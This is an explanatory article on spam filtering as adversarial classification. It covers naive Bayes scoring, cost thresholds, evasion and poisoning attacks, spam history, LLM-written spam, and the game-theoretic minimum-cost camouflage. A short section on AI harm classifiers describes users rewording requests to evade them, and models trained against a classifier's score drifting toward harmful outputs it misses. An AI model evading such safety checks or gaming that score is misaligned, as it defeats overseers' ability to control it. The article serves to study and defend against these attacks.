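# Spam filtering and content moderation as adversarial classification, and what they predict for AI harm classifiers

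## What makes classification adversarial?

Classification is adversarial when the people or systems behind the items being classified change their behaviour to get a wrong label. In the standard case, email spam, a filter sorts incoming messages into spam and legitimate mail, and spammers rewrite their messages until the filter mislabels them. Network intruders, fraudsters and webmasters who want a higher search ranking do much the same to the systems that classify them. So do people whose posts break a social media platform's rules, and people who want an AI system's help in doing harm.

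Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, formalized the problem as a game between a classifier and an adversary who reacts to it. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the start of the research field to that paper. Most learning methods assume instead that the source of the data does not react to the classifier.

### How a filter scores a message

A learned filter classifies messages by their features, which are measurable properties such as whether a message contains a given word or whether the sender's address ends in .edu. In 1998, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues described one of the first such filters in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*. They started with the words of each message, about 35 hand-picked phrases such as "be over 21", and about 20 other properties, including the hour of arrival and the share of odd characters in the subject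 line. They then kept the 500 features that best distinguished junk from legitimate mail.

The filter also has to be trained on messages that somebody has already marked as junk or legitimate. Sahami and colleagues trained theirs on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 that had arrived later. Using all three kinds of feature, it caught 98.3% of the junk and blocked no legitimate mail, an impressive result, though the test was small.

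A filter makes an error when it lets a harmful item through (a false negative, or miss) or blocks a harmless one (a false positive, or false alarm).

The method behind this filter, naive Bayes, is mostly counting. For each word, the program counts how often it turns up in the spam and how often in the legitimate mail, and takes the ratio. A message's score is then

ln [P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message)] = ln [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ ln [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

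The left side is the log-odds that the message is spam. The first term on the right holds the priors, which reflect how common spam is overall. The sum adds one weight per word. A word equally common in both classes has weight zero, and a word more common in legitimate mail has a negative weight. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of one another within each class. That is false of real text, where "free" and "click" often appear together. Sahami and colleagues did not believe the resulting probabilities were very accurate, but the classifier still labels messages well.

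Take a toy message with three words that the filter has weights for. The numbers are invented:

- "meds": +3.0
- "free": +2.0
- "click": +1.5

If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the prior term is zero. If we also leave out the evidence from absent words, which a full naive Bayes filter can count, the score is 6.5. The weight of 3.0 for "meds" means that the word is about 20 (e³) times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. Together, the three words give odds of about 665 to 1 that the message is spam, a probability of 99.85%.

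### What an error costs

Whether the filter should block at 6.5 depends on how bad each error is. A miss costs the reader a second or two of irritation; a false alarm may cost a job offer. Dalvi and colleagues gave the filter 1 point for every correct label, −1 for a miss, and a much larger penalty for a false alarm. Call that penalty c, and let p be the probability that the message is spam. Blocking then has an expected value of p − c(1 − p). Letting the message through has an expected value of (1 − p) − p. Blocking is better when

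p / (1 − p) > (1 + c) / 2

and the logarithm of the right side is the threshold that the score has to beat. Dalvi and colleagues tried penalties of 10, 100 and 1,000. The table sets the three thresholds beside the toy message's margin over each, and beside the errors that a plain naive Bayes filter made in their tests on mail that no spammer had altered to beat it.

| Penalty for a false alarm | Odds needed to block | Threshold (log-odds) | Toy message's margin | Misses among 481 spam | False alarms among 2,412 legitimate |
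|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | ln 5.5 = 1.70 | 4.80 | 94 | 2 |
| 100 | 50.5 | ln 50.5 = 3.92 | 2.58 | 124 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 500.5 | ln 500.5 = 6.22 | 0.28 | 165 | 1 |

The filter blocks the toy message at all three settings, but only barely at the last. The more a filter's owner fears false alarms, the less a spammer has to change. Even when nobody is trying to evade the filter, the setting most cautious about false alarms lets through about a third of the spam, and it blocks one fewer legitimate message than the least cautious setting.

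The threshold depends on the cost scheme. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (2000), Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues penalized errors but gave no points for correct labels, so their filter blocks a message when the odds that it is spam exceed the cost ratio itself. They chose the ratio according to what happens to blocked mail: 999 if the system deletes it, 9 if the system returns it and the sender has to resend it, and 1 if the sender's extra work doesn't matter. At 999, the threshold on the log odds is ln 999 = 6.91, and the toy message gets through.

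They also concluded that the filter was not safe enough to use at 999. Their collection held 481 spam messages, so a single false alarm, weighted at 999, was worse than letting all the spam through. The filter did better than no filter only with one particular number of features and all the training data, and nobody could count on finding that setting in practice.

### Why live mail is not a test set

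All of these figures come from fixed collections of old mail. Tom Fawcett, then at Hewlett-Packard Laboratories, argued in *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003) that such tests leave out most of what makes the problem hard. He named several ways in which filtering a working mailbox differs from filtering a test set.

The two classes are uneven in size, and their proportions change. Spam made up anywhere from 16.6% to 88.2% of the mail in published research collections. In one user's mailbox, the daily share ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. These swings change the prior term of the score. If the filter kept its prior up to date, the toy message would score about 5.7 on the day with the least spam and 8.7 on the day with the most. With a threshold of 6.22, the same three words would get through on the first day and be blocked on the second. Fawcett was concerned about the effect on research,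 since a filter that wins on a collection with 80% spam may lose on one with 40%.

Some errors also do more harm than others, as the thresholds above assume, but Fawcett added that researchers do not know how much harm each does. Only the person who reads the mail can tell what a lost message is worth. He therefore thought plain accuracy was misleading, and wanted filters tested under a range of assumptions about the harm from each kind of error.

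The content of spam also changes. Fawcett tracked terms through one archive of spam from 2002 and found that some recurred all year ("free", "click"), some appeared in a brief burst ("lagos" and "beneficiary", from a wave of bank-transfer scams), and one, "christmas", rose late in the year. In April 2003, spammers advertised packs of playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men so heavily that the *New York Times* covered it. Within months, few of the terms specific to that campaign still predicted spam.

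Finally, spam filters have opponents who adapt to them. Early spam had subject lines like "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which a simple rule could catch. Once filters scanned for such phrases, spammers began writing "v.ia.g.ra", putting invisible HTML comments in the middle of words, and padding messages with ordinary English. Fawcett expected spammers to find a way around each new filtering technique eventually.

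### Drift that depends on the filter

Researchers call any change over time in a classifier's input data concept drift. The playing cards and "v.ia.g.ra" are both examples, but only "v.ia.g.ra" is adversarial drift, meaning a response to the classifier itself. People write it that way only to get past a filter that checks for "viagra", whereas the card sellers would have sent the same words if no filter had existed.

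*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) gives three characteristics of adversarial classification. First, only the malicious class changes. Second, the change depends on the classifier in use, because the adversary studies that classifier before trying to evade it. Third, the change is always meant to make that classifier perform worse.

In adversarial classification, the data changes in response to the classifier in use. Two companies could receive the same mail today, install different filters, and face different spam a few months later because spammers adapted to each filter. The designer therefore has some control over how the spam changes. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that existing methods for learning under concept drift do not solve this problem, because they allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier. An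 adversary can also try to avoid setting off a drift alarm designed for non-adversarial change.

It is less certain how cleanly the two kinds of drift separate in a real mailbox. Sethi and Kantardzic generated the adversarial drift in their experiments by simulating attacks on existing datasets, so they knew which changes were hostile. Someone running a live filter sees only that a new word has appeared, not whether the change is hostile. The terminology also varies. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) uses "adversarial concept drift" to mean planting misleading training examples, which is a different attack.

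### Evasion and poisoning

The usual taxonomy of such attacks comes from a Berkeley group's paper, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), which sorts them along three axes. One axis, influence, separates exploratory attacks, which exploit weaknesses in an existing classifier, from causative attacks, which tamper with its training data. Biggio and Roli note that most people now call these evasion and poisoning, respectively, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the same terms in its own taxonomy.

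The other two axes describe the damage. An attack may aim to cause misses, which let harmful items through, or false alarms, which block harmless ones. It may also target one item or a broad class of items. The three axes are independent, so there are eight combinations.

Evasion is the familiar kind of attack. The spammer replaces a common spam word with a rarer synonym, or garbles it, without changing the filter itself. Barreno and colleagues mention two practical limits. The spammer needs a way to find out whether the change worked, for instance by sending probes, which are test messages sent only to see how the filter labels them. A garbled message also sells less, so past some point evading the filter is no longer worth it.

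Poisoning takes more patience because the attacker has to influence the filter's training before sending the spam. One of their examples starts from a sales pitch, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The attacker first sends a harmless message made of the same words, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages are identical to a filter that only checks which words appear. If the filter trains on the harmless one as legitimate mail, it will let the pitch through.

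An attacker can also do the reverse and fill obvious spam with ordinary business vocabulary. A filter trained on these messages learns to associate that vocabulary with spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. Both attacks work only if the planted messages get into the training data, which Barreno and colleagues thought realistic in many cases because many systems train on all the mail they can get.

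### The retraining cycle

The ordinary answer to evasion is to go round a loop of four steps:

1. Find misses, from user complaints or from checks on delivered mail.
2. Label them as spam.
3. Train a new version of the filter on the old examples and the new ones.
4. Deploy it, and start again.

*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the loop with a spammer who writes "che4p" for "cheap". The filter's training data didn't include "che4p", so the word doesn't affect its decision. After retraining, the filter treats "che4p" as a spam word.

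The same thing happens to the toy message if its author writes "m3ds" instead of "meds". The score falls from 6.5 to 3.5, and the message gets through wherever the penalty for a false alarm is 100 or 1,000. Once enough copies have gone through the loop, "m3ds" has its own weight, quite possibly higher than that of "meds", because legitimate senders such as pharmacists write "meds" but hardly ever "m3ds". Some filters Fawcett described already treated such disguises as extra evidence of spam.

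Periodic retraining needs people to label new data, and *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* describes gathering and labelling that data as expensive. Retraining also gives attackers a chance to poison the filter, because the filter now trains on messages they wrote. And retraining cannot fix some attacks. Sethi and Kantardzic discuss an attacker who knows enough about legitimate items to copy them perfectly on the existing features. New labels do not help then, and the designer has to find new features.

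Biggio and Roli call this way of working reactive: the designer learns from attacks that have already happened, and so cannot prevent one that nobody has seen before. A proactive designer simulates the attacker before deployment. They list the likely threats, run those attacks against the filter, fix the weaknesses worth fixing, and repeat the process on the repaired version. Biggio, Corona and colleagues concede that this approach does not account for unknown or changing aspects of the adversary, but they expect it to slow the reactive cycle by making each new successful attack take more time and skill.

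### Harm classifiers for AI systems

An AI harm classifier is a learned model that judges whether a text, a request or an action is harmful. Like a spam filter, it can make two kinds of error: flagging something harmless and missing something harmful. Developers use it to check what people ask of an AI system, or what the system is about to answer or do, and to block anything with too high a harm score. The opponents are then people who reword their requests to get past it, much as spammers reword their mail. Developers also use it as a cost model, which means that its score counts against another model during training. Training then pushes that model towards whatever the classifier scores as harmless, including harmful things that the classifier misses, and this can happen without anyone trying to evade it.

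## How have spammers and spam filters responded to each other since the 1990s?

Spam grew from about 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 80% by 2007. Users saw a much smaller increase because filters stopped all but a small fraction of the spam. The filters had to be changed constantly, and spammers changed their messages in response. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Hotmail, Microsoft's free mail service, where the people who ran the filters could see what spammers sent after a filter changed.

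### Hotmail, 1997 to 2007

Microsoft researchers began work on learned spam filters around 1997. To train the first ones the company shipped, 20 people collected and hand-labelled their own mail. Microsoft then didn't update the filter for many months, which did little harm because spam barely changed. Words like "sex", "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam for a long time.

Once filters became common enough to be worth beating, spammers learned which words to leave out and which innocent ones to add. Because spammers were using a wider vocabulary, Microsoft needed far more labelled mail, and it needed the labels quickly. By 2007 Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers every day to say whether a message sent to them was spam.

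Spam filters also moved from naive Bayes, which weighs each word separately, to methods such as logistic regression, which adjust all the weights together until the filter labels its training mail as accurately as possible. These newer methods could halve the amount of spam that got through, and Microsoft could train a new filter from scratch on more than a million messages in about an hour.

Spammers used two HTML tricks to hide a word such as "free" from filters while leaving it readable on the screen. One replaced a letter with its numeric HTML code, which a mail program displays as the letter. The other split the word with an invisible HTML comment or tag. Letter codes appeared in 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail in 2003, but 0% by 2004, after Hotmail and others had begun to detect them. Over the same period, split words rose from 7% to 15%.

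The difference seems to be how many forms each trick can take. Legitimate senders almost never write an "e" as a numeric code, so a simple check for the code can identify spam. But a spammer can break up a word in many ways, some of which are hard to detect.

Microsoft also learned not to trust good results on old mail. Some techniques did well on a broad range of past messages, but spammers adapted to them within a week of deployment. Spammers could open Hotmail accounts and send themselves test messages, so they found out quickly when a tactic had stopped working.

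Many campaigns also lasted about a week, so a filter that took a week to learn a campaign learned it roughly when the campaign ended. Microsoft's *How long does a spam run last, anyways?* (2006) timed one run from September 2004, with the subject line "Dan Rather must be fired!", at nine days. Runs of stock tips in 2006 usually lasted about a week.

### Image spam

According to the same Microsoft post, spam had moved from text to images within two years. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, also identified the use of graphics as the distinguishing feature of spam in 2006, when 70–80% of mail on the Russian internet was spam.

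Spammers used image spam to get past two kinds of filter. Learned filters judged a message by its words, while matching filters compared it with known spam, such as messages sent to addresses no legitimate sender would use. A spammer could beat the first kind by adding innocent words and the second by making every copy different, but the message still had to include the sales pitch. So spammers put the pitch in an image of text and added random, harmless words that the filter could read.

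The moves that followed went roughly like this:

1. Spammers stored the picture on a website and put only a link to it in the message. This was cheap, because most recipients never opened the message and so never downloaded the picture.
2. Many mail providers blocked most pictures that load from the web, but still showed pictures that came inside the message.
3. Spammers put the picture inside the message. At first it was identical across millions of copies.
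4. Filter makers began matching pictures against those in known spam.
5. Spammers varied the picture from copy to copy. Some cut it into pieces that came together only when a mail program displayed the message.

The obvious response was to have the filter read the text in the picture, but in 2007 text-recognition software was too slow to run on mail servers and probably not accurate enough against people trying to confuse it. *The game goes on* (2006), an abstract for a Virus Bulletin conference talk, lists randomized image attachments among the methods that still sometimes got past content filters. In his 2007 talk, *The Spammers' Compendium*, John Graham-Cumming, who kept a public catalogue of spammers' tricks, presented data on how well text recognition coped with obscured pictures.

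The providers' first response made spam more expensive to send, even though spammers got around it. Spammers now had to include the image in the message itself, so they paid to send it to every recipient, including those who would never look at it.

It is hard to say how much image spam there was. *Is Email Business Dying?* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2014) studied 5.5 million messages from the Spam Archive, which Bruce Guenter has collected since 1998 through addresses set up to attract spam. It found image attachments in no more than 5% of any year's messages, which seems hard to reconcile with what Microsoft and Kaspersky reported for 2006. One possible reason is that counting attachments misses pictures stored on the web. Another is that one of Guenter's traps accepted mail for any name at its domain, and by 2006 it was receiving huge numbers of near-duplicates, which could have far outnumbered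 the other messages collected that year.

### Six releases of one filter

The Spam Archive also allowed an experiment that no mail provider could run on live mail. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) ran six releases of SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, on the same 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. This let them test old releases on later spam and new releases on earlier spam.

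SpamAssassin filters spam partly with hand-written rules. One looks for misspellings of "Viagra" such as "Vigara" and "Viaggra", and others check for a malformed date or a subject line in capitals. Each rule that matches adds to the message's score, and a total above 5 normally means spam. The October 2002 release had 655 rules, and by July 2003 the developers had dropped 347 of them and added 283.

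Calais Guerra and colleagues counted how often the rules added in each release matched each year's spam. Matches declined after the release date for every release except the one from 2009, which was probably too recent for spammers to have reacted. They also compared how many rules each of the six releases matched on each message. Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, matched the most rules on more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but on less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

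Release 3.2.0 could have lost first place among the six without catching any less spam than before, because the six included a 2009 release whose developers had seen the spam of 2007 and 2008. The change in rank looks like spammers beating the filter within months, and the researchers interpreted it that way.

The researchers also recorded which releases scored each message above the threshold, then used a clustering program to group messages with similar results. The table shows the share of each group that each release caught. The last row is the average over the four groups, weighted by their size.

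| Group of spam | Share of all messages | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught mainly by the newest release | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Missed by most or all | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| Caught by all, "classical" spam | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Caught from 2007 on | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
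| All four, weighted | 100% | 30% | 39% | 35% | 44% | 80% | 87% |

Most of the improvement came in one jump, when the 2007 release began catching a group of messages that made up more than a third of the archive. That group still made up almost half of the spam at the end of the study, though the two newest filters caught nearly all of it.

Calais Guerra and colleagues also noticed that the developers seemed to write rules for a kind of spam only after it passed about 10% of the total. The group that only the 2009 release caught had stayed below that level until 2007. A spammer with an unusual method could apparently keep operating for years by keeping volume low.

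The group of spam that most releases missed was common before 2002 and then nearly vanished. The researchers suspect that an earlier release had caught it, and that the developers later dropped the rules for it because they saw so little of it. By 2010 it was growing slightly again. The spam that release 3.2.0 detected best was also growing slightly again in 2010, perhaps because the newer release detected it less well.

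Old kinds of spam never disappeared entirely, either. In 2010 the newest filter release performed best on about 60% of messages, and older releases did better on the rest. The researchers attributed this to there being many spammers, some of whom adopt new methods early while others keep using old bulk-mail software, perhaps because they know of nothing better. A filter designed as if spammers were a single opponent who always adopts new methods could therefore get worse at catching those who still use old ones.

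### Traps and public rules

The Spam Archive and SpamAssassin are both unusual in ways that affect these results. The archive's trap addresses receive no legitimate mail, so the study cannot measure false alarms, and a filter could reach 87% by being too strict. The addresses also collect spam whether or not it would have got past a working filter, and spammers who tailored a message to Hotmail had no reason to send it to Guenter.

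A single campaign can also dominate such a collection. Wang and colleagues list the most frequent words for June 2008, including "dass", "euro", "kinder", "stress" and "angst". They took "dass" for the name of a defence system on European fighter aircraft, but it is much more likely to be the German word for "that". The whole list looks like it came from one German advertisement sent many times.

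Anyone can download SpamAssassin and test a message against its rules before sending it, so spammers may abandon a trick sooner after a SpamAssassin release than after a change to a secret filter. Calais Guerra and colleagues had to switch off the rules that look up senders on blacklists, because old versions of the blacklists no longer existed. They still used the usual threshold of 5, so the real filters probably caught more spam than the table shows.

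The biggest difficulty is telling whether filters caused a spam trick to decline. Developers write a rule when a trick is common, often near its peak. Many fashions in spam would have faded after that even without a filter, as the playing-card spam of 2003 did.

### Extinction and co-existence

Calton Pu and Steve Webb studied the same question in 2006, using a single release of SpamAssassin. They treated each of its rules as a detector for one spamming technique and tracked how often the rule matched over time. Some techniques disappeared or nearly disappeared, which they called extinction. Others lasted to the end of the study even though filters detected them, which they called co-existence.

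Calais Guerra and colleagues compared these curves with the dates when SpamAssassin first included each rule, and found clear cases of both patterns. The table shows some of them, with the share of spam that used each technique before and after the rule appeared.

| Technique | Rule first appeared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid message ID imitating Outlook | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
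| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending machine gives a numeric address as its name | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

The techniques that disappeared mostly involved sloppy formatting, which a spammer can correct by updating the mailing software. Five of the ten surviving techniques the researchers list concern how the sending machine identifies itself to the receiving one. By then, spammers were sending much of their mail from ordinary people's infected computers, which may be harder to disguise than a subject line.

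Pu and Webb found that spammers' use of HTML tricks to hide words rose in 2003 and declined slowly from the end of that year, and suggested that filters were the reason. Calais Guerra and colleagues took the arrival of SpamAssassin's rules in 2004 as support. But the release containing those rules came out in June, about half a year after the decline began, so it cannot have started the decline. Other filters may have, since Hotmail was catching one of these tricks around the time the decline began.

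Irwin and Friedman (2008), in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated Pu and Webb's study on 169,274 messages, most of which came from one person's mail server and a mail system for about 3,000 school users in South Africa. Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own. They measured the share of messages that each rule matched each month. If the month-to-month changes added up to more than a set limit, they called the trend complex. They scored the remaining rules month by month, giving recent months the most weight, and classed each as co-existent or extinct.

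| Trend | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 48% | 51% |
| Co-existent | 13% | 31% |
| Complex | 39% | 18% |

Both studies found about half of the techniques extinct, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. Under Irwin and Friedman's definition, a rule counts as extinct even if it never matched a message. A technique that had almost disappeared could count as co-existent if it still turned up in the last month. The two studies also used different releases of SpamAssassin that shared fewer than half of their rules. Irwin and Friedman call the comparison severely limited, but they still suspect that every technique eventually dies out and that long-lived ones survive by changing.

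### Did spam get harder to filter?

These changes could mean that spammers were inventing better and better tricks, or only that they were replacing tricks that had stopped working. In 2004, Terry Sullivan argued in "The Myth of Spam Volatility", presented at a spam conference at MIT, that even the amount of change was exaggerated.

Sullivan started with the SpamAssassin rules that each message matched and used principal component analysis to combine these overlapping measurements into a few that keep as much of the variation between messages as possible. Two combined measurements kept 86% of the variation. According to Calais Guerra and colleagues, one that stayed the same over time accounted for 70%, and one that changed accounted for only 16%. Sullivan concluded that spam evolves slowly.

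Sullivan's data came from one man, Juntunen (2004), who wrote on the mailing list for developers of the SpamBayes filter that he had saved all the spam he had received since late 2000, about 12,000 messages, and run it through SpamAssassin. Calais Guerra and colleagues put Sullivan's dataset at 2,500 messages, so Sullivan may have analysed only part of Juntunen's collection. Juntunen brought up the result because another developer, Skip Montanaro (2004), had warned against testing filters on old mail, since what worked a month or even a week ago might not work now.

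Both of them could be right. A spammer doesn't need to rewrite a whole message to get past a filter, because changing one word, such as "meds" to "m3ds", can be enough. Such spam hardly changes when measured over all its features, so Sullivan's 16% could include every change that mattered to a filter.

Better evidence comes from the spam track of TREC, a US government-supported series of evaluations, where researchers ran their filters on the same streams of real email. The organizers found that learning filters, both old and new, performed about equally well on old and new mail. By that measure, spam had not become harder to filter. But filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks older.

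These findings favour rotation. If spammers had been making steady progress, recent spam should have been harder to filter even for a filter trained on recent examples, but the TREC organizers did not find this. The small comebacks of old spam in the SpamAssassin study also suggest rotation. But a filter without fresh examples fell behind within weeks. The difficulty had shifted from recognizing spam to keeping up with it, which by 2007 took 100,000 volunteers a day at Hotmail. The TREC organizers, one of whom also helped describe Hotmail's experience in 2007, still considered the question open.

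Wang and colleagues reached a gloomier view in 2014. They found that spammers in the Spam Archive were still changing their methods, contrary to Kaspersky's claim that email spam was a dying business because its share of mail had fallen to a five-year low in 2012. The most common topic changed often between 2004 and 2011. By the end of that period it was the recipient's account, often in messages posing as notices from social media sites. Spammers mixed links to real sites such as Facebook and Google with their own, so filters had more links to check. They also stopped copying in long lists of recipients, probably because filters had begun to count them. Messages passed through an average of two machines in 1998 and almost eight in 2013.

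Wang and colleagues found that spam had become more elaborate and concluded that spammers were becoming more sophisticated. But they did not test a filter on this spam, so they could not tell whether it was any harder to catch. Some of the change was probably not a response to filters. For example, fake notices from social media sites make sense only once most people have accounts there.

### Spam written by language models

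Large language models write fluent text on request, so spammers can easily use them to reword every message they send. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, working with the email security company Barracuda, made the largest measurement of spammers' use of these models by examining unsolicited and malicious email from February 2022 to April 2025.

*Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (Barracuda, 2025) reports that by April 2025 language models were writing 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise messages, in which the attacker typically asks a senior employee for a money transfer. These figures are estimates, because nobody can tell for certain whether a person or a program wrote a given email. The researchers assumed that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used those older messages to measure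 how often a detector wrongly flagged human writing as machine-written, then applied it to newer mail. MIT Technology Review was still citing the April 2025 estimate in February 2026, according to Barracuda (2026).

The machine-written messages were more formal than those people wrote and had fewer grammatical errors. They conveyed no more urgency, and the sales methods had not changed much. Some of the messages were reworded versions of one another, which suggests that attackers were testing which wording got past filters and drew more clicks. Spammers have long varied their wording to evade filters that match known messages, but each variant now reads like ordinary English.

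Xintian Tina Wang (2025) reports in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* that Wei Hao, the PhD student who led the study, thinks the better writing makes spam harder to detect. In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, he names evading filters as one of attackers' main uses of AI. That is plausible, but the study can't show how often they succeed, because it included only mail that Barracuda had detected. Asaf Cidon, a Columbia professor on the study, did not think it was time to panic, since there were still effective ways to counter such mail as long as it was text.

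Laboratory tests give more reason to worry. When researchers had a language model rewrite spam, SpamAssassin passed up to 73.7% of it as legitimate, compared with at most 0.4% when they replaced words from a fixed dictionary. The language model's rewriting cost 0.17 cents per message, or $1,700 for a million. In another study, learned phishing detectors scored almost perfectly when trained and tested on the same older collection, but the same kinds of detector did much worse on a new set of 16,616 emails that a language model had written in three languages.

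These tests covered research systems and a free filter. A large mail service also assesses the sender and can retrain its filter when a new kind of spam appears. Teesside University has published a test of Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo with phishing mail written by GPT-4, but it used only 63 messages. In the same project, a model that combines many decision trees labelled 96% of messages correctly from their style alone. The most useful features were signs of urgency and sentence complexity. With 63 messages, one more error would lower the model's result by about 1.6 percentage points.

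Experiments on people suggest that personalization makes phishing more dangerous than fluent writing does. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (USENIX, 2026) had 7,700 participants. A program searched the web for each participant's email address and wrote a message based on what it found. These messages drew almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing, and it made no difference whether a person or a language model had written the generic version. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), which had 101 participants, personalized messages written entirely by AI had a 54% click rate. Messages by human experts had the same rate, and ordinary scam mail had a rate of 12%.

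Neither experiment measured filtering, but personalization should make it harder too. Filters that look for copies of earlier spam rely on spammers sending the same message to many people, and a message written for one person has no earlier copy.

Mail companies have begun to use language models as well. Cloudflare, which also sells mail security, uses them to sort malicious messages by type, such as the common type that imitates a sales pitch from another business. Its engineers then build specialized filters for these types or retrain existing ones. Cloudflare says the sorting lets it find new techniques earlier, often before customers have reported many misses. This is the company's account of its own product, but the method does address what had become the slow part of the work at Hotmail, which was labeling mail by hand.

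Language models are less reliable when they do the filtering themselves. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) found that they recognized phishing well but still confused spam with legitimate mail. Wanted and unwanted advertisements can contain the same words, and only the recipient knows which is which.

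## What is the spammer's cheapest evasion, and what is the filter's best reply?

Spammers mostly found their tricks by trial and error, and filter makers responded to them one at a time. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues showed how to calculate the cheapest changes that get a given spam past a naive Bayes filter, and then the filter that does best once spammers make those changes. People were rebuilding filters by hand each time spammers learned to beat them, and the researchers hoped to automate part of that work.

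### The two players' utilities

The players are the filter's owner and a spammer. Let x be a message and y its true class, spam or legitimate. The spammer has a strategy A that turns x into A(x), and the filter C labels whatever arrives. The spammer can't alter other people's mail, so A leaves legitimate messages as they are. Each player wants to maximize an average over all mail:

filter's utility = Σ P(x, y) · [U_C(C(A(x)), y) − V(x)]

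spammer's utility = Σ P(x, y) · [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

U_C contains the points and penalties from the earlier threshold calculation. V(x) is the cost of measuring the message's features. It is close to zero for email but can be large in counter-terrorism, where measurement may take many staff and expensive equipment. U_A is the spammer's payoff, which Dalvi and colleagues set at 20 for a spam that gets through and 0 otherwise. W is the total cost of the spammer's changes.

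In *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), the spammer's cost of evading the filter is lost sales. The spammer starts from the email that makes the best pitch, and every change makes the pitch a little worse. Removing the product's name would weaken it more than removing most other words.

The two utilities are not exact opposites, because an added word lowers the spammer's utility and a false alarm lowers the filter owner's, in both cases without benefiting the other side.

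The usual way to solve such a game is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Dalvi and colleagues state a theorem, without printing the proof, that an equilibrium always exists if each change from one message to another either costs one unit or is impossible, and that a computer can find it in time polynomial in the number of possible messages.

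This has limited practical use. A filter that checks for only ten words can distinguish 1,024 different messages, and there are 2^1,024 ways to label them as spam or not. Both players would also need to know the exact probability of every message. And an equilibrium strategy assumes that the opponent plays optimally, which the researchers thought highly unrealistic.

They therefore studied a much shorter game:

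1. The owner trains naive Bayes on ordinary mail, as if no spammer will react.
2. The spammer finds the best changes against that filter.
3. The owner finds the best filter against those changes.

### The cheapest disguise

Naive Bayes adds up word weights, so every change to a message takes a known number of points off its score. The spammer has to remove at least the margin by which the message exceeds the threshold. Number the possible changes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let δ_i be 1 if the spammer makes change i and 0 if not. The problem is then to

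minimize Σ W_i · δ_i

subject to Σ g_i · δ_i ≥ margin

where W_i is the cost of change i and g_i is the number of points it removes. If a word has several possible replacements, the spammer can choose at most one of them. Dalvi and colleagues call the result the minimum-cost camouflage.

The earlier toy message contains "meds", "free" and "click" and scores 6.5. Suppose the spammer knows three good words, or words typical of legitimate mail. These are "meeting", with a weight of −2.0, and "draft" and "notes", with −1.5 each. These weights are invented, like the earlier ones. The table shows the disguise that needs the fewest word edits and the one that needs the fewest character edits.

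| Penalty for a false alarm | Points to remove | Fewest words | Fewest characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.80 | 3 ("meeting", "draft", "notes") | 17 |
| 100 | 2.58 | 2 (any two) | 10 ("draft", "notes") |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 1 (any one) | 5 ("draft" or "notes") |

At the threshold of 1.70, the spammer needs all three words, which bring the score down to 1.5. At 6.22, any one of them is enough, even though the filter gives the original message a probability of spam close to 1.

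A spammer who wants to add as few words as possible can add the best good words in order until the message gets through. The choice is harder if the spammer wants to add as few characters as possible. "Meeting" removes the most points, but at the middle setting the two shorter words get the message through with fewer letters. In general this is a version of the knapsack problem, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. Dalvi and colleagues handled this by rounding the scores to whole steps, which lets a program build up the answer from smaller cases.

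The spammer then disguises the message only if doing so costs less than the gain from getting it through. With a gain of 20 and a cost of 1 per word, the toy message is worth disguising at every setting. If the gain were only 2.5, the spammer would still disguise the message when that took one or two words, but not three. The filter with the lowest threshold would then block the message, because evading it would cost more than the spammer would gain.

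### The filter's reply

The spammer's changes affect only one of the probabilities that naive Bayes uses, namely how likely a spam is to look like the message that has arrived. The overall share of spam and the look of legitimate mail stay the same. If x′ is the message that arrives, the filter replaces P(x′ | spam) with

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every original x for which A(x) = x′

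This is the total probability of the original spams that the spammer would have turned into x′. It includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged, either because naive Bayes already lets it through or because no disguise is worth the cost. The filter then uses the same threshold as before.

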